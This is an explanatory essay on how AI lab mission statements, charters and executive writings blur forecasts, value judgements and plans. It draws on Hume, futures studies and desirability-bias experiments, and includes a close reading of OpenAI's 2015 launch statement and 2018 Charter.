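# Conflating likely and desirable outcomes in AI lab mission statements and strategy

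## Forecasts, value judgements and plans: how they get mixed up

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Such labs write a great deal about the future in mission statements, charters, essays by their executives, and safety frameworks, which are policies on the safeguards a lab will apply when its models reach stated levels of danger. Governments also publish AI strategies, and lab executives testify before legislatures. Much of this material concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work, though the labs define it differently. Some of it concerns superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

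These documents mix forecasts of what AI will do, judgements about what it should do and plans for what the author intends to do, often in one sentence. Conflating them means mistaking one for another, or assuming that one settles another. Critics accuse lab executives of presenting the outcomes they want as inevitable, but critics can make a similar mistake by treating the outcomes they fear as certain.

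Confusing a forecast with a plan has practical consequences. Suppose the people of a small town hear that a chemical plant "will open here next year". If they take this as a forecast, they start preparing for the plant, but if they take it as the owner's plan, they may ask the owner to build it elsewhere.

### Four kinds of claim

A forecast is a claim about how probable an outcome is, whether or not anyone wants it. "There is a 40 percent chance that AI will outperform the best human programmers by 2029" is a forecast, and someone who dreads that outcome could give the same number as someone who hopes for it. The systems theorist Erich Jantsch called forecasting "a probabilistic statement" made with relatively high confidence, in a 1967 definition that appears in *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity*. A lot of writing about AI omits the probability. A reader of "AI will transform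 medicine" cannot tell whether the author thinks this is 55 percent likely or 99 percent likely.

A conditional forecast states how probable an outcome is if a named party acts in a named way. The sociologist Daniel Bell thought the purpose of studying the future was to make such forecasts. In a 1967 passage that Candy quotes in *The Futures of Everyday Life*, Bell wrote that the central effort was to sketch "the likely results of different choices", so that a political community could see what it would have to give up to satisfy its various desires. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) distinguishes a forecast of the most likely development from a "what-if" scenario, which starts from some specified event.

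Almost every forecast about a technology depends on conditions, whether stated or not. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that the United States would have more than 1,000 working reactors by 2000. In March 2026 there were 96, according to *What's up with all the tech titan manifestos?*, a Fast Company Middle East commentary on essays by AI executives. The prediction depended on utilities continuing to order reactors and the public continuing to accept them. Neither did, although the physics of reactors had not changed.

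A value judgement is a claim that an outcome is good or bad, however probable it is. It usually needs to specify for whom, because an outcome such as cheap automated legal advice may be good for tenants and bad for junior solicitors. A plan is a statement of what the speaker intends to do, and the speaker can change it.

Forecasts, value judgements and plans are easy to confuse in English because the same words can express more than one of them. "It will rain in March" is a forecast, while "we will release the model in March" has the same grammar but states a plan that the speaker can cancel. "AGI should arrive by 2030" can mean that the speaker thinks it is likely or that the speaker thinks it ought to happen. "We expect" can introduce a prediction or a demand, as when an employer expects staff to arrive at nine.

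### No "ought" from "is" alone

The philosophical case for separating forecasts from value judgements goes back to David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he observed that writers on morals would start by stating what is the case and then, without notice, move on to what ought to be. He asked them to explain how the second kind of claim follows from the first.

*Hume on Is and Ought* (Pigden, 2011) treats the gap between "is" and "ought" as a point of logic. The conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain anything of substance that the premises lack, so a conclusion about what ought to happen needs a premise about what ought to happen. For example, "Machines will do most translation by 2030, therefore schools ought to stop teaching it" does not follow without an added premise such as "schools ought to teach only what people will be paid to do". Many people will reject that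 premise once it is stated, including some who fully accept the forecast.

The rule that logic alone cannot take us from facts to value judgements is narrower than its reputation suggests. Pigden stresses that it does not show that value judgements are mere feelings, or that they cannot be true. It also leaves open whether a definition might bridge the gap, as the meaning of "bachelor" does between "Fritz is a bachelor" and "Fritz has no wife". Someone might hold that "good" means "whatever helps human beings flourish", and then argue from facts about flourishing to conclusions about what is good. But that person has to state the definition so that others can dispute it. Pigden regards the rule as a truism that becomes important only when someone denies it. Few people who write about AI would deny it. More often, they leave out the value premise, and readers fill it in without noticing.

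Conversely, the fact that it would be wonderful if AI cured dementia implies nothing about whether it will. However, a wish is evidence about the future when the person who holds it has the means to act on it.

### Possible, probable and preferable futures

The academic field of futures studies makes a similar distinction. Inayatullah's *Futures Studies* (2013) defines the field as the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures. Futurists usually credit this division to a 1981 article by Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future. But the futurist Andrew Curry, in a talk republished by The Good Men Project, traces it to Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) and also finds it in a diagram in a 1974 paper by Amara. For Toffler, probable futures needed a science and possible futures an art. Preferable futures needed a politics, because people disagree about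 what they want and no expert can settle the question by measurement.

Voros (2001), in *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios*, defines possible futures as those that might happen, even if they depend on knowledge nobody has yet. Plausible futures are those that could happen given what people know today. Probable futures are those that are likely to happen, partly because present trends continue. Preferable futures are those that somebody wants, and they "derive from value judgements". A preferable future can fall into any of the other classes, so you can't judge how likely a future is just from knowing that someone prefers it.

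Voros uses the Moon landing as an example. When President Kennedy adopted it as a goal in 1961, the knowledge to do it did not exist. Engineers created that knowledge over the following decade, and the landing went from possible to plausible to probable, and then happened. Kennedy's wish changed the odds through a plan with a budget. Similarly, several rich companies want to build AGI, which is decent evidence that somebody will, and forecasters should take it into account. But it is evidence about what those companies will do, and they could do something else.

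Amara also proposed three premises for the field, which Voros paraphrases: the future is not predetermined, it is not predictable, and present choices influence it. Voros supports the first with the uncertainty principle of quantum physics, which is an odd choice because large-scale events such as sunrise can be certain even if the behaviour of particles is not. The third premise matters more here and doesn't depend on physics. Anyone who accepts it should be wary of inevitability claims, meaning statements that a development will happen whatever anyone does.

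Values influence which questions analysts ask about the future, but they need not dictate the answers. Some scholars in the field doubt that the probable and the preferable can be separated neatly. Inayatullah writes that how people see the world shapes the future they see, and Candy holds that good work on the future acknowledges the desires behind it. They have a point, since an analyst who forecasts computing power but never wages has already made a choice about what matters. Still, two analysts with opposite politics can both estimate the probability that AI will do half of all bookkeeping by 2030, and in 2030 they can see whose estimate was closer.

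### Five forms of conflation

In the simplest case, someone thinks an outcome is more likely because they want it, as in "AI could end poverty, so I am confident that it will." Psychologists call this desirability bias, or wishful thinking, and have studied it in experiments. Writers rarely state the inference so openly. More often, they describe a benefit warmly and at length, and shift from saying it "could" happen to saying it "will" by the end of the passage.

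A forecast can also turn into an endorsement, as in "Children are going to grow up with AI tutors, so schools should embrace them." Hume asked for an explanation of this kind of step from "is" to "ought". Psychologists use the term anticipatory rationalization for judging an outcome better because one expects it to happen. The forecast may be right, and that would give schools a reason to prepare. But whether they should welcome the tutors or restrict them depends on whether the tutors are good for children.

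Speakers also mix up forecasts and plans when they describe their own plan as an outside event. For example, the head of a company that is training a new model might announce, "Far more powerful systems will arrive next year," as if describing the weather. *When tech bros predict the future, boo loudly*, in The New World, sets out the philosopher Carissa Véliz's argument that predictions about people, unlike weather forecasts, can influence what they predict, sometimes enough to make it come true. The executive's prediction is even odder because the executive could cancel the predicted event.

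An organisation can write a mission statement that assumes a technology will exist and addresses only how it should turn out: "Our institute works to make sure that superintelligence treats people well." This leaves out whether anyone should build superintelligence. Borretti, in *On Inevitability* (2026), says that the websites of AI safety organisations typically read this way, and argues that belief in inevitability and belief in desirability reinforce each other. People who think superintelligence is coming regardless look for a good version of it, and people who have grown attached to that version have little reason to ask whether it has to come. Borretti gives no data for this argument. Assuming that something will exist is a problem to the extent that people can choose whether it does. A flood agency, for example, need not ask whether there should be rain.

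The last form is presenting unwillingness as impossibility. For example, an executive says "Nobody can slow this technology down" but has never proposed a slowdown to any competitor. The claim is appealing because of a principle usually ascribed to Kant, that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Saying "we cannot" also lets the speaker avoid explaining why they will not. Some things really are impossible, but a speaker who believes this should be able to name the obstacle and say what would remove it.

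The word "inevitable" can express several of these at once, partly because it doesn't specify a date. Borretti points out that almost anything will happen over a long enough period, and suggests attaching a number of years to the word. Without one, people move from "this will happen eventually" to "we may as well do it now", but the fact that everyone will die eventually is no reason to die today. The commentator in Fast Company Middle East distinguishes two kinds of inevitability. Weak inevitability means that existing AI will not go away, which is hard to deny. Strong inevitability means that superintelligence and rapid deployment across the whole economy are certain, though these need chips, energy, land, capital, favourable regulation and willing customers. The commentator also argues that nobody would bother to write a manifesto about something inevitable. This argument is weaker, because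 people write at length about ageing populations, which they cannot prevent but can prepare for.

### A test for any sentence

A reader can separate the claims in most sentences about the future of AI by asking how probable the outcome is, whose actions that probability depends on, whom the outcome would be good or bad for, and who decides.

Consider an invented sentence of a familiar type: "AI will do most office work within ten years, so we must lead."

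The speaker gives no probability, and it is unclear which event one would apply to. "Will do" might mean that AI could perform the tasks, or that employers will have handed them over to AI, which could take many years longer. Suppose the speaker, when pressed, chooses the second meaning and says 60 percent.

The next question is how far that figure would fall if the speaker's own company stopped. If it would fall only to 55 percent, the outcome barely depends on the company, and "will" is a fair word. If it would fall to 30 percent, half of the predicted probability comes from the speaker's own plans, and the sentence is largely an announcement of those plans. The question also has to cover what several parties could do together. Withdrawing alone might lower the figure by only 5 points for any one of five companies, while all five withdrawing together would lower it to 10 percent. Each company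 could then correctly say "it will happen without us", although the group could probably prevent it.

The sentence ends in "must" but contains no value judgement. The missing premise could be that the change will benefit customers, that it will harm clerks less if this company manages it, or that shareholders deserve a return. "Lead" is also ambiguous, since it could mean being first, being safest or selling the most.

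It is also unclear who decides, since "we" could mean a company or a country. A company's board can decide to build the product, but it doesn't control whether other firms buy it, and it doesn't write employment law. Fast Company Middle East's commentator argues that business customers have more influence over the course of AI than most politicians do, because the whole build-out depends on their purchases. That is debatable, but it adds a decision-maker whom the original sentence left out.

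A speaker who had answered all these questions might write: "We think there is about a 60 percent chance that employers will have given most of today's office work to AI by 2036, and about a 55 percent chance if we stay out of the market. Many clerks would be worse off and many customers would be better off. We believe our products would do less harm than our competitors', so we intend to build them. Legislators should decide how far employers may use them." This would make a much worse slogan, but it lets a reader accept the forecast and reject the plan, or demand evidence for the claim about competitors, on which most of the argument depends.

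The test applies equally to the labs' opponents. The argument "AI will destroy the middle class, so governments must stop it" has the same gaps. Borretti is careful about the word "inevitable", but he writes that a world in which humans are economically useless will in time be a world without humans. He gives no probability for this, although his case for preventing superintelligence depends heavily on it.

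### What does not count as conflation

A sound plan needs both forecasts and value judgements, so a document is not at fault for containing both if readers can tell them apart. Someone who takes an umbrella thinks rain is likely and would rather stay dry, and neither alone would be a reason to take it. Amara and Salancik say in *Forecasting* that a scientist wants to test a model, while a futures researcher wants one good enough to let people make decisions. In France, Gaston Berger's school of *prospective* went further. It made a project for the future its main element and invited people to choose the most desirable of the futures open to them. Berger's followers mix the probable and the desirable on purpose, and they say so. Voros, writing for organisations, treats exploring the options, deciding between them and carrying out the decision as separate but interdependent activities.

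A person may want an outcome and also have good grounds for expecting it, so optimism alone does not show that they have conflated the two. A forecast that turns out wrong may still have been honest. A lab may also be right to revise its forecast after changing its plans, if the forecast was conditional on those plans.

It is hard to tell from a single sentence whether an executive who both hopes for AGI and predicts it based the prediction on the evidence or on the hope, because the wording is often identical. Dated statements by the same author over several years are more informative, because a reader can check whether the forecast changed when the evidence did or when the author's preferences did.

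## Experiments on how wishes and expectations shape each other

Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93 percent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73 percent of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would, though he lost badly. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) opens its review of research on desirability bias with these figures. Later researchers found the same pattern among soccer fans, gamblers and professional investment managers.

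This looks like wishful thinking, but the figures don't show whether voters' preferences shaped their forecasts. Voters who hear good things about a candidate may both like him more and rate his chances higher. Voters may also back a candidate because they expect him to win, which political scientists call the bandwagon effect. To show that a wish changes a forecast, an experimenter has to create the wish, for example by paying some people if an event happens and others if it doesn't. Krizan and Windschitl searched for experiments that did something like this with outcomes participants could not influence, and found only 17 reports.

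### From wish to forecast

In the oldest of these experiments, from 1951, the psychologist Marks told children what proportion of a pack was picture cards and asked whether they expected to draw one. A picture card won a point with some packs and lost one with others. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. In 1953 Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found a much smaller gap, with 61 percent expecting a good card and 48 percent a bad one.

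An odds ratio puts such results on a common scale. It is the odds that people predict an event when they want it, divided by the odds when they don't, so a ratio of 1 means that the wish made no difference. Irwin's ratio was 1.7 and Marks's was 15.9. Krizan and Windschitl left out Marks's study as an outlier and pooled 12 samples, totaling 841 adults, from games of chance. The pooled ratio was 2.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.89 to 2.71. At that ratio, if half of a group predicts a card that would cost them money, about 69 percent would predict the same card when it pays. Rewarding people for accuracy, or just telling them to be accurate, made little difference (2.09 with such incentives and 2.31 without), although few studies tested this.

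The effect nearly disappears when researchers ask for a probability instead of a prediction. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) showed people a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked how likely a random draw was to produce one of the colours. People who stood to gain from that colour did not consistently give higher probabilities than people who stood to lose. Their average was 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary) higher in the first experiment, but 0.45 and 0.63 lower in the third and fourth. Krizan and Windschitl pooled nine samples from several laboratories, with 286 people in total, and found a gap of 0.01 standard deviations.

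At least one experiment is an exception. Biner and colleagues made sure that half of their participants were hungry, then offered everyone a hamburger for picking the winning card out of ten. The hungry participants were 0.40 standard deviations more confident of winning.

Windschitl and colleagues (2010), in *The Desirability Bias In Predictions*, propose that a wish changes what people predict but not the odds they give because people often judge the chances realistically and then guess in the direction they would like. Someone who knows that half the cards are pictures has no good reason to prefer "picture" or "no picture" as a guess, so they may as well name the card they want, while still believing the chance is 50 percent. The pooled card experiments fit this explanation fairly well. The odds ratio was highest, at 4.26, when the chance was even, and lowest, at 2.55, when it was one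 in ten, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Biased probability estimates are hard to find in games of chance, because anyone can work out the right answer from the pack of cards, while contests and markets leave more room for judgement. In the five experiments on contests and markets that Krizan and Windschitl could pool, with 409 people in total, wanting an outcome raised its estimated probability by 0.20 standard deviations. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that is a shift of 3 points.

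The individual results behind that average vary widely. Price divided people arbitrarily into two dart-throwing teams and asked how likely each team's player was to land closer to the bullseye. Members favoured their own team by 3 to 10 percentage points. Bar-Hillel and Budescu promised people a ticket for a $75 lottery if one side won an imaginary contest, which slightly raised their estimates of that side's chances (by 0.15 standard deviations). When the ticket depended on whether the Dow Jones index would move by 20 points in a week, the promise had no effect, possibly because the experimenters also offered $20 for the most accurate answer. Krizan and Windschitl ran a trivia contest in which participants earned more if their teammate won. They were too optimistic about their teammate on easy topics such as fast food and too pessimistic on hard ones such as baroque music, so overall they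 showed no wishful thinking.

Klein's experiment bears most closely on technology forecasting. Participants judged which of two people would win a ten-round contest at estimating numbers of dots, and stood to win $15 if a particular contestant won. Those who had learned the result of the first round were biased towards the contestant they wanted to win, while those who had seen no play were not. The effect across the whole study was fairly large, at 0.71 standard deviations. The wish seems to have influenced how much participants read into limited evidence. Similarly, an enthusiast might take one impressive AI benchmark score as the start of a trend, while a sceptic might take it as a fluke.

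Experience may not stop people from predicting what they want to happen. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) point out that information helps people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but people can also use it to justify the prediction they prefer. Paying people for accuracy doesn't reliably remove the bias either. Simmons and Massey (2012) found that fans were much more likely than neutral observers to predict that the fans' team would win, even when a correct answer paid well. Many of the optimists also gave answers to follow-up questions that suggested they believed their predictions, which counts against treating every wishful prediction as a harmless guess. However, fans also differ from neutral observers in other ways, such as what they know about the team, so their wishes may not explain the whole difference.

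Wishful thinking can also spread from one person to another. In two experiments with laboratory financial markets, Seybert and Bloomfield found that people bet more heavily on events they wanted. Other traders took the heavy bets as a sign of good information and became too optimistic, so the market made the bias worse. This is a reason to be cautious about treating AI investment as evidence of how soon AGI will come. The money makes AGI more likely by paying for research, but some of it may come from investors relying on other investors' apparent confidence.

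A different theory would explain high probabilities among both enthusiasts and pessimists, but the evidence for it is weak. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, argued that people judge high-stakes events, good or bad, to be more likely than neutral ones because they mistake their own excitement or dread for a sign that the event will happen. He reported four studies in support, one with soccer fans. The theory could apply to superintelligence, which some people expect to end disease and others expect to end humanity. But de Molière and Harris (2016) could not reproduce the effect, either by repeating the earlier studies or by testing the idea in new ways. Their combined analysis favoured the view that it does not exist, so it is a poor basis for claims about AI forecasters.

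### Expert panels

Most of the people in these experiments were not experts on what they were predicting. Governments and companies that want long-range forecasts often use a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own over several rounds. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi studies in which panellists had rated the probability and desirability of each possible development. Compared with developments they felt neutral about, panellists gave higher probabilities to those they wanted and lower probabilities to those they did not want. The gap shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear. We can't expect discussion to remove a bias that the whole panel shares, because no panellist would offer an opposing view.

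Ecken and colleagues also proposed adjusting the experts' probability estimates after the study according to how desirable the experts found each development. As a simplified example, suppose that estimates rise by 4 percentage points with each step up the desirability scale. If a panellist rates a development two steps above neutral and gives it a 60 percent probability, the correction lowers that estimate to 52 percent. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (2021) describes an attempt to use the correction, which took a lot of work, mainly because the data needed restructuring. The paper recommends simpler checks, such as the correlation between the desirability and probability ratings.

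Neither the correction nor the simpler checks can separate bias from knowledge, because nobody assigned the panellists their wishes at random. The same problem arose with the 1932 voters. Suppose that battery experts like cheap storage and also know that several factories for it are nearly finished. Their probabilities would rise with their preferences because of what they know, and the correction would discard some of that knowledge. The correction is probably best used as a warning that people with different preferences should review a panel's numbers.

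### From forecast to wish

Expectations can also shape preferences, as *Not by desire alone* notes in a discussion of the bandwagon effect. The best-known experiments on this are in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002). "Sour grapes" means belittling something good that you probably won't get, as the fox does in Aesop's fable, and "sweet lemons" means finding merit in something bad that you probably will get.

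In the week before the 2000 presidential election, Kay and colleagues approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts attributed to a group of experts with an excellent record. The forecasts ranged from a 51 to 43 percent win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. Participants then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be on a nine-point scale.

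Republicans rated each candidate, Bush or Gore, higher when the forecast favoured him. The test statistics imply that the forecast accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in Republicans' ratings of each man. Among Democrats, it accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in ratings of Gore. Democrats also rated Bush higher when the forecast favoured him, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People without a party showed no effect, which is some evidence against a simple bandwagon effect, because that should have moved uncommitted voters most.

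Kay and colleagues acknowledged that participants in the election study may have been responding to Bush's popularity, since a forecast that he will win also implies that many people like him. So they ran a second experiment in which popularity played no part. They told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a change in tuition, which would be a very large or very small increase or decrease. Students rated a very large change as more desirable when it was more likely, whether it was an increase or a decrease. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings of very small changes. This interaction between the size of the change and its likelihood explained about 6 percent of the variation in ratings.

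Both experiments changed how strongly participants felt without reversing anyone's preferences. Republicans still much preferred Bush, and students still much preferred to pay less. Someone who dreads mass automation is unlikely to start wanting it after reading a confident forecast, but may object to it less.

In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) examined how people respond when an expected change takes effect. When San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles, she surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban and 50 others the following week. The second group viewed the ban more favourably, though both samples were very small and made up of different people. In the next study, 248 smokers in Ontario reported how much they smoked in various places before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. They answered again either just before or just after the ban began.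 According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018), only those who answered after it began revised their memories, saying they had done less of their smoking in the forbidden places, which made the law seem less of a loss.

Laurin's third study is the strongest because it followed the same people over time and she registered her analysis plan in advance. She asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, again shortly before his inauguration in January, and again in the three days after it. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, participants were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about him after the inauguration as to become more negative. The shift also appeared among people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration and among people who said they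 had learned nothing new about him. Laurin concludes that polls taken before a policy starts will overestimate how much opposition remains afterwards.

How people react to a restriction seems to depend heavily on how certain it is. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012) reports two studies in which people learned of a restriction on their freedom. When the restriction was sure to take effect, they viewed it more favourably than a control group did and valued the lost freedom less. When it was not certain, they reacted in the opposite way. If this carries over to AI, "superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does" would tend to produce acceptance, while "superintelligence is likely unless governments act" could produce resistance, even if the two speakers had nearly the same probability in mind. The studies dealt with ordinary restrictions, though, not a technology that people may hope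 to profit from.

### People who forecast AI

None of these experiments asked about AI, and there is much less evidence about people who forecast AI than about voters and sports fans. A study of AI forecasters' biases would need to record how likely each person thinks AGI is by some date and, separately, how much they want it by then. Asking whether AI will turn out well is not enough, because the answer is another forecast, and some people who think AGI would probably go well would still like it to come later.

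The experiments suggest that wishful thinking is more likely in a lab's flat predictions than in its numerical estimates. "AGI will arrive this decade" resembles a prediction about a card, which wishes influence easily, while "we put the chance at 60 percent" resembles the numerical estimates that barely moved. The same executive could write both, and the first might be wishful even if the second is sober. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that wishes influence people less when they know that events will show whether they were right. A forecast about "transforming the world" mostly can't be checked that way, unlike one with a date and a clear definition of AGI. For claims that nobody can check, research on motivated reasoning in general is more relevant, and Krizan and Windschitl find the evidence for it compelling.

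Krizan and Windschitl excluded studies of outcomes that people could influence, because someone who wants an outcome and has the means to pursue it, as Kennedy did with the Moon landing, has good reason to expect success. The same is true of a lab executive who wants AGI and is spending billions of dollars on it. Desirability bias would be easier to detect in forecasts of things the lab controls less, such as whether AI will raise ordinary wages or how quickly hospitals will adopt it.

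Even if surveys show that lab staff expect AGI sooner than outside forecasters do, selection could explain the difference without wishes affecting anyone's forecast. People who expect AGI soon and welcome it have a good reason to work on it, while people who think it is far off or dangerous have good reasons to work elsewhere. For example, if half of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI by 2035, half welcome it, and there is no connection between the two opinions, then 250 people hold each combination of views. If labs recruit 40 percent of those who both expect and welcome AGI, and 10 percent of everyone else, they end up with 175 staff, of whom 71 percent expect AGI by 2035, compared with 45 percent of the researchers outside.

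In the same example, a survey taken only inside the labs would be even more misleading. Among staff who welcome AGI, 80 percent expect it by 2035, compared with 50 percent of those who don't welcome it. Recruitment produced this entire gap, even though it looks just like desirability bias.

Other explanations would produce similar figures. Lab staff may know something outsiders don't because they have seen unreleased models. Or they may have joined because they thought AGI was coming anyway and grown fonder of it since, as the students did with the tuition increase. Desirability bias also doesn't explain early forecasts of superhuman AI from people who dread it and warn against it, such as the researchers at the AI Futures Project. They may have other reasons to lean towards early dates, such as wanting their warnings to be heard in time.

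Following the same people over several years would help to separate these explanations. If new recruits already had short timelines before they applied, selection is the more likely cause. If their timelines shorten after they join, researchers could ask them to predict events that their employer neither controls nor has private knowledge of, and check the answers against what happened. If those answers consistently leaned towards the outcomes they wanted, it would be hard to explain this by control or inside information.

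Researchers could run such a study on people, but published documents are harder to test. A lab's charter or essay may have several authors, and lawyers or communications staff may have changed "could" to "will" or the reverse. The experiments make it plausible that wishes have influenced some of these texts, but they can't show that wishes influenced any particular one.

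## Founding missions and the OpenAI Charter, 2015 to 2026

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. The first step is a plan, while the second assumes that sufficiently intelligent machines could solve most other problems and that people would be glad if they did. A slogan can't reasonably be expected to include probabilities, but this one also doesn't address whether anyone should take the first step.

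OpenAI began five years later as a non-profit, and its founders said much more about what they expected. In their launch statement of 11 December 2015, they called the outcome of the venture uncertain and declined to guess when human-level AI might arrive (OpenAI, 2015). They cited the field's history, in which people once thought that solving chess would reveal how to build human-level intelligence but got programs that searched through huge numbers of moves. They also said it was as hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do as how much good.

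Up to this point, the founders' forecasting was careful, though it included no numbers. They had written that AI would match people at nearly every intellectual task only "in the extreme case". In the next paragraph, they wrote that it was "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach" and began the following sentence with "When it does", treating only the date as uncertain. They then argued that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, and they hoped to grow OpenAI into one.

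This argument works only if human-level AI would arrive at about the same time without OpenAI and the outcome would be better with OpenAI involved. The founders defended neither assumption. Their backers had committed $1 billion, which could plausibly change the timing, although the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

An undated "About" page from when OpenAI had 60 staff more bluntly described AGI as something that "will be the most significant technology ever created by humans", and gave the mission as building safe AGI and spreading its benefits widely. It also quoted the computer scientist Alan Kay, one of OpenAI's advisers, as saying that the best way to predict the future is to invent it. If OpenAI was applying that idea to AGI, then "will be" was partly a forecast and partly a statement of what OpenAI intended to do.

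### Leaving only "how"

OpenAI now gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". This could mean that any AGI that exists must benefit everyone, in which case OpenAI could succeed by helping to prevent AGI altogether. It could also mean that OpenAI succeeds only if AGI exists and everyone gains from it. Similarly, an agency could ensure that nuclear power harms nobody by closing every reactor, but it would have to keep some running to ensure that nuclear power benefits everybody.

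OpenAI means the second reading, since it describes the outcome it wants as "safe and beneficial AGI". Its staff can therefore argue about safety methods, release dates and who gets access without disputing the mission, but someone who thinks nobody should build AGI disagrees with the mission itself. An organisation can legitimately choose such a mission. Readers conflate likely and desirable outcomes when they take the mission as evidence that AGI is coming, or take the expected arrival of AGI as the reason the mission is right.

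In *The Power of Inevitability*, Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025) analysed 44 texts, including blog posts, leaked emails, podcasts and congressional testimony, and concluded that OpenAI consistently frames AGI as inevitable. They call this inevitability "less a statement of fact and more fundamentally an object of desire". They are right that "inevitable" overstates what anyone could know. But they don't report how many of the texts make the claim or how many hedge it, and OpenAI's launch statement hedges about both dates and outcomes. The texts alone also can't show that the claim expresses desire, because an executive can both want AGI and predict it.

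A lab's leaders can reopen part of the question of whether to build advanced AI, even after its mission has treated that question as settled for years. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

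### The Charter's four easier principles

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a page-long statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The software developer Willison (2026) found in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the Charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019.

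The mission statement at the top gets mixed results on the test of probability, dependence, beneficiaries and decision-makers. OpenAI gives no probability and says the timeline is uncertain. It is unusually clear about whose actions matter, saying that it will try to build AGI itself but will also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. The beneficiaries are "all of humanity", which is a very demanding standard when the machines would outperform people at most paid work. On a strict reading, the mission would fail if even one translator lost a career and got nothing in return. The statement refers to the decision-makers as "we" throughout.

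The principle on distributing benefits is properly conditional. OpenAI commits to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for everyone's benefit, without assuming that it will obtain any. It also says that its primary fiduciary duty, or main obligation to act in another's interest, is to humanity.

The principle on technical leadership has the weakest support. OpenAI says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This "must" is a conditional forecast that OpenAI would have little effect on how AGI turns out if it stayed out of the race. Most of the company's strategy rests on that forecast, but the Charter contains no evidence for it, and there is some evidence against it. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI about its governance, which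 suggests that influence doesn't always require training frontier models. But the attorneys general had legal powers that ordinary campaign groups lack, and influence over one company's governance is much less than influence over AGI.

In the Charter's principle on cooperation, OpenAI writes that it expects that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". This is phrased as a forecast, but OpenAI decides what it publishes. In 2015, it had said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish.

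The remaining principle, on long-term safety, commits OpenAI to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to promote the use of that research by others. More unusually, it promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

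This promise clearly separates a forecast, a value judgement and a plan. The trigger is a forecast of a rival's success, with a probability and a time limit. The value judgement is that a rushed race would be bad, and that AGI from a careful rival would be better than one. The plan is to stop competing and assist the rival. Someone could share the worry about racing but put the rival's chances at 10 percent, or accept the forecast but think OpenAI should keep competing. If the rival's chances rose from 40 to 60 percent, OpenAI would switch from competing to assisting, but its value judgement would stay the same. Forecasts should work this way in a strategy, but they rarely do in documents of this kind.

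The promise also gave outsiders a way to distinguish wanting AGI to go well from wanting to own it, since a company that only wanted to win would have no reason to say in advance when it would give up. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by opponents of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes Brockman drawing the same distinction: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one of the ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

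However, the Charter doesn't say who estimates the rival's chances or who decides whether the rival is safety-conscious. If OpenAI makes both judgments, it would lose its business by answering "yes". The experiments on contests suggest that people interpret limited evidence in favour of the side they want to win, and evidence about a rival's unreleased models is very limited.

"Before we do" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the rival gets close while OpenAI is still far away, or that the rival is likely to finish first in a tight race, the situation OpenAI said it feared.

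The suggested trigger also works badly when there are several rivals. If three careful labs each had an independent 30 percent chance of building AGI within two years, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. The labs would be in a dangerous race, but none would have reached 50 percent, so OpenAI would have nobody to assist. This problem may have seemed remote in 2018, when there were fewer serious contenders.

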